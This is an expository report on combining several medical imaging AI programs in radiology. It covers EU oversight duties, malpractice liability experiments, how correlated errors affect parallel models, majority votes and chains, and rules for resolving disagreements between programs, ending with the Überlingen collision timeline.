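EU law places more explicit duties on the people who use AI. The AI Act, as adopted, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias as a danger overseers should be aware of. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

That rule is sensible for a human integrator, but it applies to one AI system at a time. A hospital could name the same competent radiologist as overseer of each of six programs without anyone asking whether one person can oversee all six during a busy night shift.

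Medical AI also has to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, found that the two laws differ in their approach to risk management and to monitoring after sale, and that companies are unsure how to combine the technical documents. The review also reports uncertainty about the exemptions for devices that an institution makes for its own use. This could affect a hospital that writes a small program to merge several products' flags into one list. A mistake in such a program could hide a correct flag from the radiologist, even though the program may look like an office convenience.

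### Who answers when a patient comes to harm

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The dispute is often about the breach, which increasingly depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. American juries decide this after hearing experts for both sides, while in Germany judges decide, relying heavily on independent court-appointed experts. A patient may also sue the hospital, for example over how it chose or ran the software, or the software company, arguing that the product was defective or its warnings inadequate.

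A composite system makes it harder to say who was at fault. Suppose a hospital uses Aidoc's product to detect diverticulitis and a2z's to detect free gas in the abdomen. A patient with a perforated colon has both. Aidoc's product flags the diverticulitis, but a2z's misses the gas. The radiologist reports diverticulitis without a perforation, and the surgeons operate a day too late.

Aidoc can reply that its flag was correct. a2z can reply that its program missed 12 of 112 scans with free gas in the company's test, so one more miss is consistent with the performance the FDA accepted. The hospital can reply that it followed both companies' instructions. Responsibility then falls on the radiologist, because both products' labelling makes clinicians who receive a notification responsible for viewing the full images. That may well be right, since the gas was visible. But if the missing flag reassured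 the radiologist, the combination of programs contributed to the error, and none of the four parties clearly had the job of testing that combination.

How a court would judge a radiologist who rejects a flag also matters. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran what they believe was the first experiment on this kind of question. About 1,350 US adults (after exclusions) read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times higher, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults.

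| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose best isolates the AI's effect. In 2020, a doctor who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than one who overrode it, at either dose. In 2023 the difference was 0.42 points, again at both doses. American laypeople still seem to hold it against a doctor who overrides an AI, but much less than in 2020. It is unclear whether the public has become more skeptical of AI or the two samples differed in some other way.

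Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, who are closer to the experts a German court would appoint. They too rated a colleague who accepted the AI's standard advice higher than one who rejected it (6.03 against 5.31), so medical training doesn't seem to remove the effect.

A radiologist's miss is a different kind of error from a wrong chemotherapy dose, which is a treatment decision. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a team led by Michael Bernstein asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. One case was a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention AI, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when an AI had found it.

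Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its negative results that are wrong. Where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

The radiologist's working routine also affected how people judged a missed bleed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after.

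Reading twice doesn't suit triage software very well, because the radiologist usually knows about the flag before the first reading. It suits detection software better, since that software can hold back its marks until the radiologist has looked at the images, but it still takes extra time. It also may not protect the radiologist in every case. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

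Participants in all these experiments read a short written case, without hearing rival experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most real malpractice claims settle before trial, although expectations about juries influence the settlements. The percentages are therefore a poor forecast of verdicts. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because separate research groups found it and it held for two kinds of medical decision.

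The experiments also cover only cases in which the patient came to harm. In the radiology cases where the AI and the doctor disagreed, the AI was right. In practice, Aidoc estimates that about three in four of its dissection flags would be false alarms, so a radiologist who overrides one is usually correct, and the case never reaches a jury. But the radiologist has to decide without knowing whether the flag is a false alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on both radiology studies, argues that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with the AI push radiologists to agree with it, which leads to unnecessary scans, tests and worry for patients.

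That pressure probably grows with the number of programs, because each one adds flags that the radiologist must either follow up or reject on the record. None of these experiments gave participants more than one AI, so it is unclear how a jury would treat a radiologist who sided with one program against another. The defense that worked best in Bernstein's study, telling jurors how often the AI is wrong, would also be harder to use with several programs. If a radiologist misses a condition that none of the hospital's programs flagged, jurors would need to know how often scans with no flags turn out to be abnormal, which the hospital will know only if it has measured it.

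## What happens to error rates when many models run together?

A hospital can use the specificity of each flag in Aidoc's eleven-condition product to estimate how often the product flags a patient who has none of the conditions, but it has to make an assumption about how much the errors overlap. The simplest assumption is that the errors are independent, so that if one program is wrong about a scan, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. Experiments on software, language models and imaging models have mostly found this assumption to be false. Correlated errors can make a composite system better or worse, depending on how its models are arranged.

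### Parallel models

Let a be a program's false-alarm rate, the share of patients without the condition whom it flags anyway (1 minus the specificity). A patient with none of the conditions avoids a flag from one program with probability 1 − a, and from n independent programs with probability (1 − a)^n. So:

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^n

A program with a specificity of 98%, which is within the range Aidoc reported, wrongly flags 2% of patients who don't have its condition. If eleven such programs make errors independently, together they wrongly flag 19.9% of patients who have none of the eleven conditions (1 − 0.98^11).

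If the programs all raised their false alarms on the same scans, only 2% of these patients would get a false alarm, but each of them would get eleven. If no scan got more than one, the share would be 22%. The total is 220 false alarms per 1,000 patients in every case. If the false alarms are independent, the share is near the top of this range because two rarely fall on the same patient by chance.

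The chance of a false alarm grows quickly with the number of findings. For a system that checks for 100 findings, like the one Harrison.ai describes, the chance would be 87% at the same specificity. Keeping it at 5% would require a specificity of about 99.95% for each finding.

A company can get close to that by setting a high threshold, but the program then misses more cases. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* evaluated a commercial program that looks for lung clots on scans ordered for other reasons. Only 32 of the 4,344 scans it analyzed showed a clot. The program flagged 27 scans, 21 of them correctly, and its specificity was 99.9%, but it missed the other 11 scans with clots.

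Most programs have a lower specificity, so when a condition is rare, most of their flags are wrong. Suppose each of the eleven conditions affects 1% of the patients scanned, no patient has two of them, and every program has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 98%. Of 1,000 patients, 110 have one of the conditions, and the programs correctly flag about 107. Each program also wrongly flags about 20 of the 990 patients without its condition. That adds up to about 218 false flags, so only one flag in three is correct. If the false alarms are independent, about 284 patients get at least one flag, and 38% of those patients have one of the conditions.

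The average positive predictive value of a hospital's flags falls if it adds programs that look for rarer diseases, though buying more programs doesn't itself lower the value of any flag. A program with the same accuracy for a condition that affects one patient in 1,000 would give about one correct flag for every 20 false ones. This effect tends not to show in clearance studies because often close to half of their patients have the disease (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*), as in Aidoc's appendicitis test.

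*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare chance to compare the formula with how much false alarms overlap in practice. The study ran three programs for detecting brain bleeds on the same 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital, 4.5% of which showed a bleed. The programs raised 105, 94 and 39 false alarms. If these had been independent, the three together would have wrongly flagged about 233 different scans. The actual number was at most 209, because that total also includes bleed-free scans flagged by the two radiologists who had read each scan.

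So the false alarms overlapped only slightly more than chance predicts. The overlap may have been small partly because the programs made different kinds of mistakes. One program placed 85 of its 110 false marks on the falx, a fold of membrane between the halves of the brain, or on nearby veins. Another made all 17 of the marks for which the reviewers could find no cause.

Overlap matters more for missed diseases. In the earlier example of the perforated colon, the patient gets no flag only if the programs for diverticulitis and free gas both miss. If each program misses 5% of its cases and the misses are independent, both will miss in 0.25% of such patients. If the misses overlap completely, both will miss in 5%, twenty times as many, even though each program is just as accurate as before.

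### Cross-checks and majority votes

Suppose a hospital uses three independent models as a cross-check, each model is right 90% of the time, and the hospital accepts the majority's answer. The majority is right if all three models are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

The same calculation works separately for sensitivity and specificity. If both are 90% for each model, the result depends on how many models must detect the disease before the radiologist gets a flag:

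| Models that must agree | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| All three | 72.9% | 99.9% |

The majority rule is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785. The theorem assumes that an odd number of voters choose independently between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Five models that are each 90% accurate reach 99.1%, and nine reach 99.9%. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) states that several such theorems carry an optimistic message about the wisdom of crowds. If p is below one half, however, adding voters makes the majority less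 accurate.

Common-cause errors break the independence condition. Suppose 30% of each model's errors are common to all three, perhaps because the models learned from the same mislabeled scans. All three are then wrong together on 3% of cases. On the other 97%, each model is wrong independently with a probability of about 7.2%, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. Two or more models make these independent errors on about 1.4% of all cases, so the majority is wrong about 4.4% of the time and its accuracy is 95.6%.

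That is still much better than one model, but adding more models will not help much. Even a thousand could not exceed 97%, because they would all fail on the same 3% of cases. Three independent models do slightly better than 97%. With other patterns of error, voting can be less accurate than a single model. If the models always went wrong in pairs, the majority would be right only 85% of the time.

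Models can also err on the same cases without sharing training data or design, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose each model is right on 97% of easy scans but only 27% of hard ones, and one scan in ten is hard. Each model is again 90% accurate overall. Even if the models err independently on each scan, a majority vote of three is right only 91.6% of the time, because it is usually wrong on the hard scans.

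This example helps explain a philosophical objection to the theorem. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) argues that the justification for each premise depends on the notion of probability used, and that no notion justifies both premises at once. We may reasonably treat the models' errors on a particular hard scan as independent, but the models are not better than chance on that scan. They are much better than chance when averaged over all scans, but then their errors are not independent.

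The theorem also assumes equally good voters. If one model is 95% accurate and two are 80% accurate, their majority is right 94.4% of the time even if their errors are independent, so the hospital would do better to use the best model alone.

A single number, the correlation ρ between two models' errors, is often enough to estimate what overlap costs. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the models have the same error rate and always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both models are wrong as:

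p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. If both are 10%, the chance that both models are wrong is 1% plus 9% times ρ. In the example with 30% common errors, two models are both wrong 3.5% of the time, so ρ is about 0.28. A related formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent models whose votes would carry about as much information as those of n correlated models. For the three models in that example, this number is 1.9. Adding more models can't raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 3.6 here.

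### Chains

If a chain has five steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five steps succeed with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. This assumes that any one error spoils the final result and that no later step repairs it. The chain would succeed 75% of the time if no two steps ever erred on the same case, and 95% if all five always erred together.

Overlapping errors therefore help a chain, because five errors on one patient spoil only one result. They damage a majority vote for the same reason:

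| | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven parallel models, 98% specificity: patients with none of the conditions who get a flag | 22% | 19.9% | 2% |
| Majority of three models, each 90% accurate: correct answers | 100% | 97.2% | 90% |
| Chain of five steps, each 95% reliable: correct results | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |

The step that sends data to a model is an easily forgotten part of the chain. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection*, the program never analyzed 1,179 of the 5,523 scans. These included scans of three patients with lung clots, which were not sent to the program because the hospital had not set up the system to send those types of scan. The program found 21 of the 32 clots on the scans it received (66%), or 60% of all 35 clots.

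A person who checks the output of each step can improve a chain a good deal. Let r be the reliability of a step, c the share of its errors that the person catches and corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly changes. After the check, the step is right with probability:

r(1 − f) + (1 − r)c

If the person catches 80% of the errors and never spoils a correct output, each step becomes 99% reliable and the chain succeeds 95% of the time. If the person also spoils 2% of the correct outputs, the chain succeeds only 86% of the time. If they spoil more than about 4%, the checks do more harm than good, because correct outputs are so much more common than errors. It is probably safer for the person to send a doubtful output for a second look than to change it immediately.

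One check at the end would work as well as five if the person could still catch 80% of the chain's errors there, but often they can't, because a later step can hide the mistake, as the grade does in the earlier spleen example. A check between steps must therefore catch outputs that look normal but are wrong.

Checks that depend on the models' own doubt tend to miss these errors, because a person who sees only the doubtful cases can't correct a confident mistake. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) describes a chain of language-model agents that judged whether a chatbot's replies about self-harm were safe. An agent passed uncertain cases to the next agent and, if the doubt remained, to a person. On 112 examples, the fastest version gave about 12 wrong labels per run, mostly safe replies that it labeled unsafe, and sent an average of 0.2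 cases to a person. When each agent answered five times instead of once, about 4 cases reached a person, but the number of wrong labels stayed about the same.

### Do separately built systems fail independently?

Software engineers faced this question with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

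Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 preliminary tests, the programs went through one million more. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

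The students hadn't worked together, and the first common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer after rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student considered only one of the two ways this can happen. The researchers thought the specification did not cause these faults. Some parts of a problem seem to be harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there.

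Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. They had concluded only that, for one small program, several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent. This doesn't rule out that several versions are more reliable than one.

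A repeat of the experiment with AI coding agents supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems, using many models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when 115 such failures were expected. Many programs contained the same geometric mistake: they used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

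Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. No group of three failed more than 419 times. But groups in which at least two programs had the common mistake gained almost nothing. Voting is good at removing errors peculiar to one model but not errors that several models share.

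Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other than their accuracy suggests, although they make fewer errors.

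*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models would have been right on almost every such item. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a person who monitors the outputs can't tell shared errors from genuine agreement.

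Voting can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but nobody would have known which model to believe.

Buying models from different makers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two language models both accept a false claim, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method of doing this, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered at least as much as the difference between them.

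These results are only a rough guide to radiology, because general language models learn from much of the same text, while companies that make narrow imaging models often have their own collections of scans. The false alarms in Stockholm overlapped only slightly, which suggests that programs from different companies can differ a good deal. There is less reason to expect such differences among models that one company builds from one foundation model.

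### Specialists adapted from one foundation model

An imaging foundation model usually contains an encoder, which turns a scan into a list of numbers describing its features. A company can train a small added part, called a head, to use these numbers to answer a question about appendicitis, and another head for kidney stones. If the encoder loses a faint detail or responds strangely to a metal implant, both heads receive the same faulty description. Training the heads further can't restore information that the encoder has removed.

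In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for models that outline structures in medical images, such as polyps in the bowel or the optic disc in the eye. They trained four heads on each of 11 public encoders, leaving the encoders unchanged, and scored every outline by how well it matched the experts' outline. Heads on the same encoder, or on two closely related ones, did well and badly on the same images, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 depending on the task. For other pairs of encoders, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.68. Even four models with four different encoders were equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.9 independent ones.

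Fine-tuning the encoder as well had mixed effects on how different the models were. On one of the eye tasks, it raised the correlation between models with different encoders from 0.31 to about 0.6, and four such models were then worth about 1.7 independent ones, down from 2.4. This is probably because all the encoders had now learned from the same training images. For the polyp images, fine-tuning made almost no difference.

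Unlike these models, Aidoc's eleven flags each answer a different question. A detail that matters for kidney stones may be irrelevant to appendicitis, so the correlations between the flags are probably well below 0.87. But the flags share the same input. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a guide for radiologists, most false alarms for unexpected lung clots come from lymph nodes and from blurring when the patient moves. Blurring can affect a whole scan, so it could mislead several programs at once, even if they came from different companies.

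When that happens to a healthy patient, the patient may get three or four false flags. A radiologist could easily mistake these for separate pieces of evidence of a serious illness, although they all come from one blurred scan. But a patient with a perforated colon becomes more likely to get no flag at all. Replacing the foundation model could also change the errors of all eleven flags at once, so a hospital would need to recheck every flag, including those the company hadn't meant to improve.

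### Does the radiologist fail on different cases?

A human integrator can miss the same cases as the programs, even though people and programs learn so differently that the human should be the most independent part of the system. In Järlevi and colleagues' data, the first radiologist missed 24 of the 176 brain bleeds, and Aidoc's program, the best of the three, missed 17. If their errors had been independent, about two bleeds would have been missed by both, but the actual number was seven. A weaker program found 64% of all the bleeds but only 3 of the 24 that the first radiologist had missed, so it did much worse on the cases where the radiologist needed help.

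The true overlap may be even larger, because the researchers counted a scan as bleed-free without rechecking it if both radiologists and all three programs had called it negative. A bleed that all five missed would therefore count as five correct answers.

The radiologists in Stockholm had read the scans without seeing any AI output. Working together can make a person's and a model's errors more alike, and either can influence the other. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which doctors worked with a language model. The model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but its list included all of them in only 3% when it answered first.

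Before a hospital starts using a model, Amoei and colleagues recommend having doctors and the model judge the same cases separately and counting how often both are wrong. In their example of 1,000 cases, doctors are wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.7%. If the hospital finds that both are wrong on 1.5%, the second check is catching fewer errors than the separate error rates suggest. As a possible limit, they propose rejecting a model if both are wrong more than 1.2 times as often as expected by chance.

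Few hospitals could meet that standard, because joint errors are rare. The researchers calculated that a doctor and a model with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. The problem is worse for systems that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify the assumption of independence for software that must be extremely reliable. A hospital that can't run a large enough audit should probably plan for some overlap in errors.

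## What should happen when two models disagree?

Two programs that look for the same disease will disagree about some patients. In May 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a study led by Ahmed Maiter of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in England that compared seven companies' chest X-ray programs. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* reports that the programs' sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and their specificity from 58.9% to 98.4%.

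The team ran all seven programs on the same X-rays, from 5,235 adults whose primary care doctors had sent them for a chest X-ray for any reason. The hospital's specialist cancer team had confirmed lung cancer in 1.6% of these patients. In 1.4% (72 patients) the tumor was visible on the X-ray in retrospect, and these visible cancers were the main test. The hospital's radiologists had already reported every X-ray, so *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection* also gives figures for them:

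| | Lowest program | Highest program | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% (calculated from the other figures) |

Three programs found more of the cancers than the radiologists did, and four found fewer. All seven raised more false alarms than the radiologists, by between 10 and 2,039. A flag from the program with the lowest positive predictive value raised the chance of a visible cancer only from 1.4% to 1.5%.

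The programs also agreed poorly with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They often flagged different patients, according to EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*. Hall (2026) reports in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software* that the pattern was similar among the 72 patients with visible cancers, so the rarity of the disease doesn't explain it.

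The study covered one hospital and one X-ray system. It tested the programs without a doctor and didn't measure how well their marks lined up with the tumors. But a hospital that bought any two of the programs would need a plan for when they disagree.

### Why models disagree

The simplest cause of disagreement is a difference in thresholds. Two programs might rank patients in exactly the same order of suspicion, but one flags the top 41% and the other only the top 2%. They would disagree about 39% of patients, and their kappa would be only about 0.06, although neither has information the other lacks. The radiologist can resolve such a conflict by looking at the scores instead of the flags.

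Even a single program can give different answers at different thresholds. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) describes a Danish test of four commercial programs, one of which ran at both a high-sensitivity and a high-specificity threshold. In one patient with a very slightly collapsed lung, only the high-sensitivity setting detected it. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* reports a similar difference between two companies' programs on 1,707 X-rays. One was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific for all three.

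Thresholds don't explain everything that happened in Sheffield, however. Six of the programs gave a continuous score, so the team could calculate an AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 and differed significantly in 9 of the 15 pairs, so some programs were better than others at telling patients with cancer from patients without it.

Programs may also define their outputs differently. Only two of the seven had a specific category for cancer, and the researchers had to convert the programs' labels to a common set before comparing them. If one program marks any nodule and another marks only nodules that look cancerous, both are right when only the first marks a harmless nodule. Reading the two products' instructions might resolve this conflict, but looking harder at the X-ray will not.

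Models may appear to disagree because one of them doesn't check a certain type of input, which is easy to overlook. One of the Danish programs didn't look for fluid around the lungs on X-rays taken from front to back, which hospitals often use for patients who can't stand. On such an X-ray, three programs might flag fluid while the fourth reports none because it never checked. The fourth program's result is then missing rather than negative, as it is when a scan never reaches the software.

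Sometimes one model is wrong. An 86-year-old woman in the Sheffield study had a classic sign of lung cancer on her X-ray, and three of the programs detected nothing. A radiologist could probably resolve that disagreement in seconds. In less obvious cases, it makes sense to check first that both programs processed the right image, then what their outputs mean and how close the scores are to the thresholds. A disagreement that remains after those checks is more likely to come from a real mistake.

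### Answers that cannot all be true

Programs for different diseases can also disagree. In another Sheffield patient, a 77-year-old woman with two nodules in her right lung, one program labeled the abnormality as an infection. Suppose a hospital runs both a tumor program and a pneumonia program, and for the same shadow the first gives a 60% chance of cancer and the second a 70% chance of infection. Each answer is plausible by itself, since the two diseases can look alike on an X-ray. But if the shadow has only one cause, the two chances can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one is too high.

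The radiologist first has to decide whether both answers could be correct. A tumor can block an airway and cause the lung beyond it to collapse or become infected, in which case two labels are correct. For the 86-year-old woman, one program outlined the right area but labeled it a collapse, and nothing in its output suggested cancer. A doctor who accepted that label might treat the collapse without looking for its cause.

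If the answers exclude each other, voting doesn't help, because each program assesses only its own disease. The radiologist needs evidence that distinguishes between the diseases. For example, an X-ray from two years ago showing the same shadow would count strongly against pneumonia.

### How much evidence a conflict provides

When two programs answer the same question, we can calculate what their disagreement implies. Suppose 1.4% of a group of patients have a visible lung cancer, as in Sheffield. Program A has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, and program B has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. A flags a patient and B does not.

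The calculation uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an output in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. For A's flag it is 75% / 10% = 7.5. For B's lack of a flag it is 50% / 98% = 0.51. If the programs' errors are independent, we can multiply both by the odds of cancer before the test:

(0.014 / 0.986) × 7.5 × 0.51 = 0.054

Odds of 0.054 correspond to a probability of about 5%. If both programs had flagged the patient, B's likelihood ratio would have been 50% / 2% = 25, and the probability about 73%. Per 100,000 patients, the four possible results are:

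| Result | Patients with cancer | Patients without cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 525 | 197 | 73% |
| Only A flags | 525 | 9,663 | 5% |
| Only B flags | 175 | 1,775 | 9% |
| Neither flags | 175 | 86,965 | 0.2% |

When A flags a patient and B does not, the patient is still almost four times as likely to have cancer as the average patient in the group. B misses half of all cancers, so its negative result only halves the odds.

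The 73% is much less reliable than the 5%, because it depends on the two programs rarely raising a false alarm about the same patient. Common-cause errors make shared false alarms more frequent. In the Danish test, for example, all four programs flagged a fold of skin as a collapsed lung. Suppose A also raises half of B's false alarms, a correlation of only about 0.19. Then 986 patients without cancer get two flags instead of 197. If the programs still both flag 525 of the cancers, the chance of cancer after two flags falls from 73% to 35%. If A raises all of B's false alarms, the chance falls to 21%.

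The same overlap barely changes the estimated risk for the patient whom only A flags. The chance of cancer rises from about 5% to about 6% with or without the overlap, because A raises so many false alarms that B doesn't share. A hospital that doesn't know how much its programs' errors overlap can therefore still estimate the chance of cancer fairly well when they disagree like this, but it should be more careful when they agree.

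### Rules for resolving a conflict

A hospital could use any of several simple rules. With programs A and B, independent errors and the same 100,000 patients, they give these results:

| Act if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients acted on | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 87.5% | 88.2% | 12,860 | 1,225 |
| Both flag | 37.5% | 99.8% | 722 | 525 |
| A flags (A has precedence) | 75% | 90% | 10,910 | 1,050 |
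| B flags (B has precedence) | 50% | 98% | 2,672 | 700 |

Acting on either model's flag misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms, as in the earlier cross-check with three models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows a flag. A false alarm matters little if the X-ray is just read sooner, but it matters more if the patient is sent straight to a CT scan. Maiter and colleagues made the same distinction when discussing how to choose a single program.

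Fixed precedence is quick and easy to check afterwards, but it wastes information. If the hospital always follows A, it gains nothing from running B on those patients. Precedence makes more sense if it depends on the circumstances. For example, the hospital could follow B for one type of X-ray and A for another, or follow B when A can't process the image.

Weighting by evidence means estimating the chance of disease and acting if it is high enough. The cutoff depends on how much worse one error is than the other. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary CT scan, the hospital should act whenever the chance of cancer is above 5%. That includes the patient whom only A flags, whose chance is just above 5%. If a miss is 15 times as bad, the cutoff is about 6%, and the hospital should act only when B flags the patient.

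Except for giving A precedence, each simple rule roughly matches what weighting recommends for a particular balance between the harm of missed cases and the harm of false alarms. No cutoff supports giving A precedence, because a flag from B alone is better evidence than a flag from A alone. Weighting can do better than any simple rule if it also uses the programs' scores, since a score far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one just above it. But it needs good local estimates of sensitivity, specificity, prevalence and overlap. If those are wrong, the hospital will make errors that are hard to notice because the resulting percentage looks precise.

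Another reader adds new evidence. Suppose a radiologist as accurate as those in Sheffield reads the X-ray that only A flagged, without seeing either program's output. If the radiologist's errors are also independent, a "yes" raises the chance of cancer from 5% to about 70%, and a "no" lowers it to about 2%. Even after a "no", the patient's risk is above average, because the Sheffield radiologists missed about 40% of the visible cancers. The real effect is probably smaller, since people and programs miss some of the same cases, as they did with the brain bleeds in Stockholm.

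The additional reader is most useful if their weaknesses differ from those of the programs. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two radiologists and two AI systems on chest CT scans from 102 patients. The radiologists had trouble with faint, hazy nodules. The AI systems did worse on patients with many nodules, nodules near the center of the lung, and large masses. If two programs disagree about a large mass, it seems sensible to give the radiologist's opinion more weight than usual.

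The reader should preferably form an opinion before seeing the models' outputs, because automation bias and fear of being blamed for overruling an AI could make a later opinion less independent.

A different test can settle more disagreements than another opinion about the same image. A CT scan, for example, would usually show whether a suspicious shadow on an X-ray is a fold of skin. The hospital then makes fewer wrong decisions but pays for more scans, and some patients have unnecessary radiation and worry. In the Sheffield study, if every extra false alarm had led to a CT scan, at about £120 each, the total cost would have ranged from £1,200 to £244,000 depending on the program.

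Scanning everyone whom only A flags would take about 19 scans, costing £2,300, for each cancer found. That figure leaves out the harm to patients and the delay for others who need the scanner, so the scans are worse value than they sound. When the models' answers cannot all be true, a further reader or another test is usually the only option, because the other rules work only if the models are answering the same question.

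### Why precedence must be settled beforehand

A radiologist can usually spend a few minutes on a conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, two flight crews over Überlingen in southern Germany had about half a minute. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude. Both had TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, gives the sequence:

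| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
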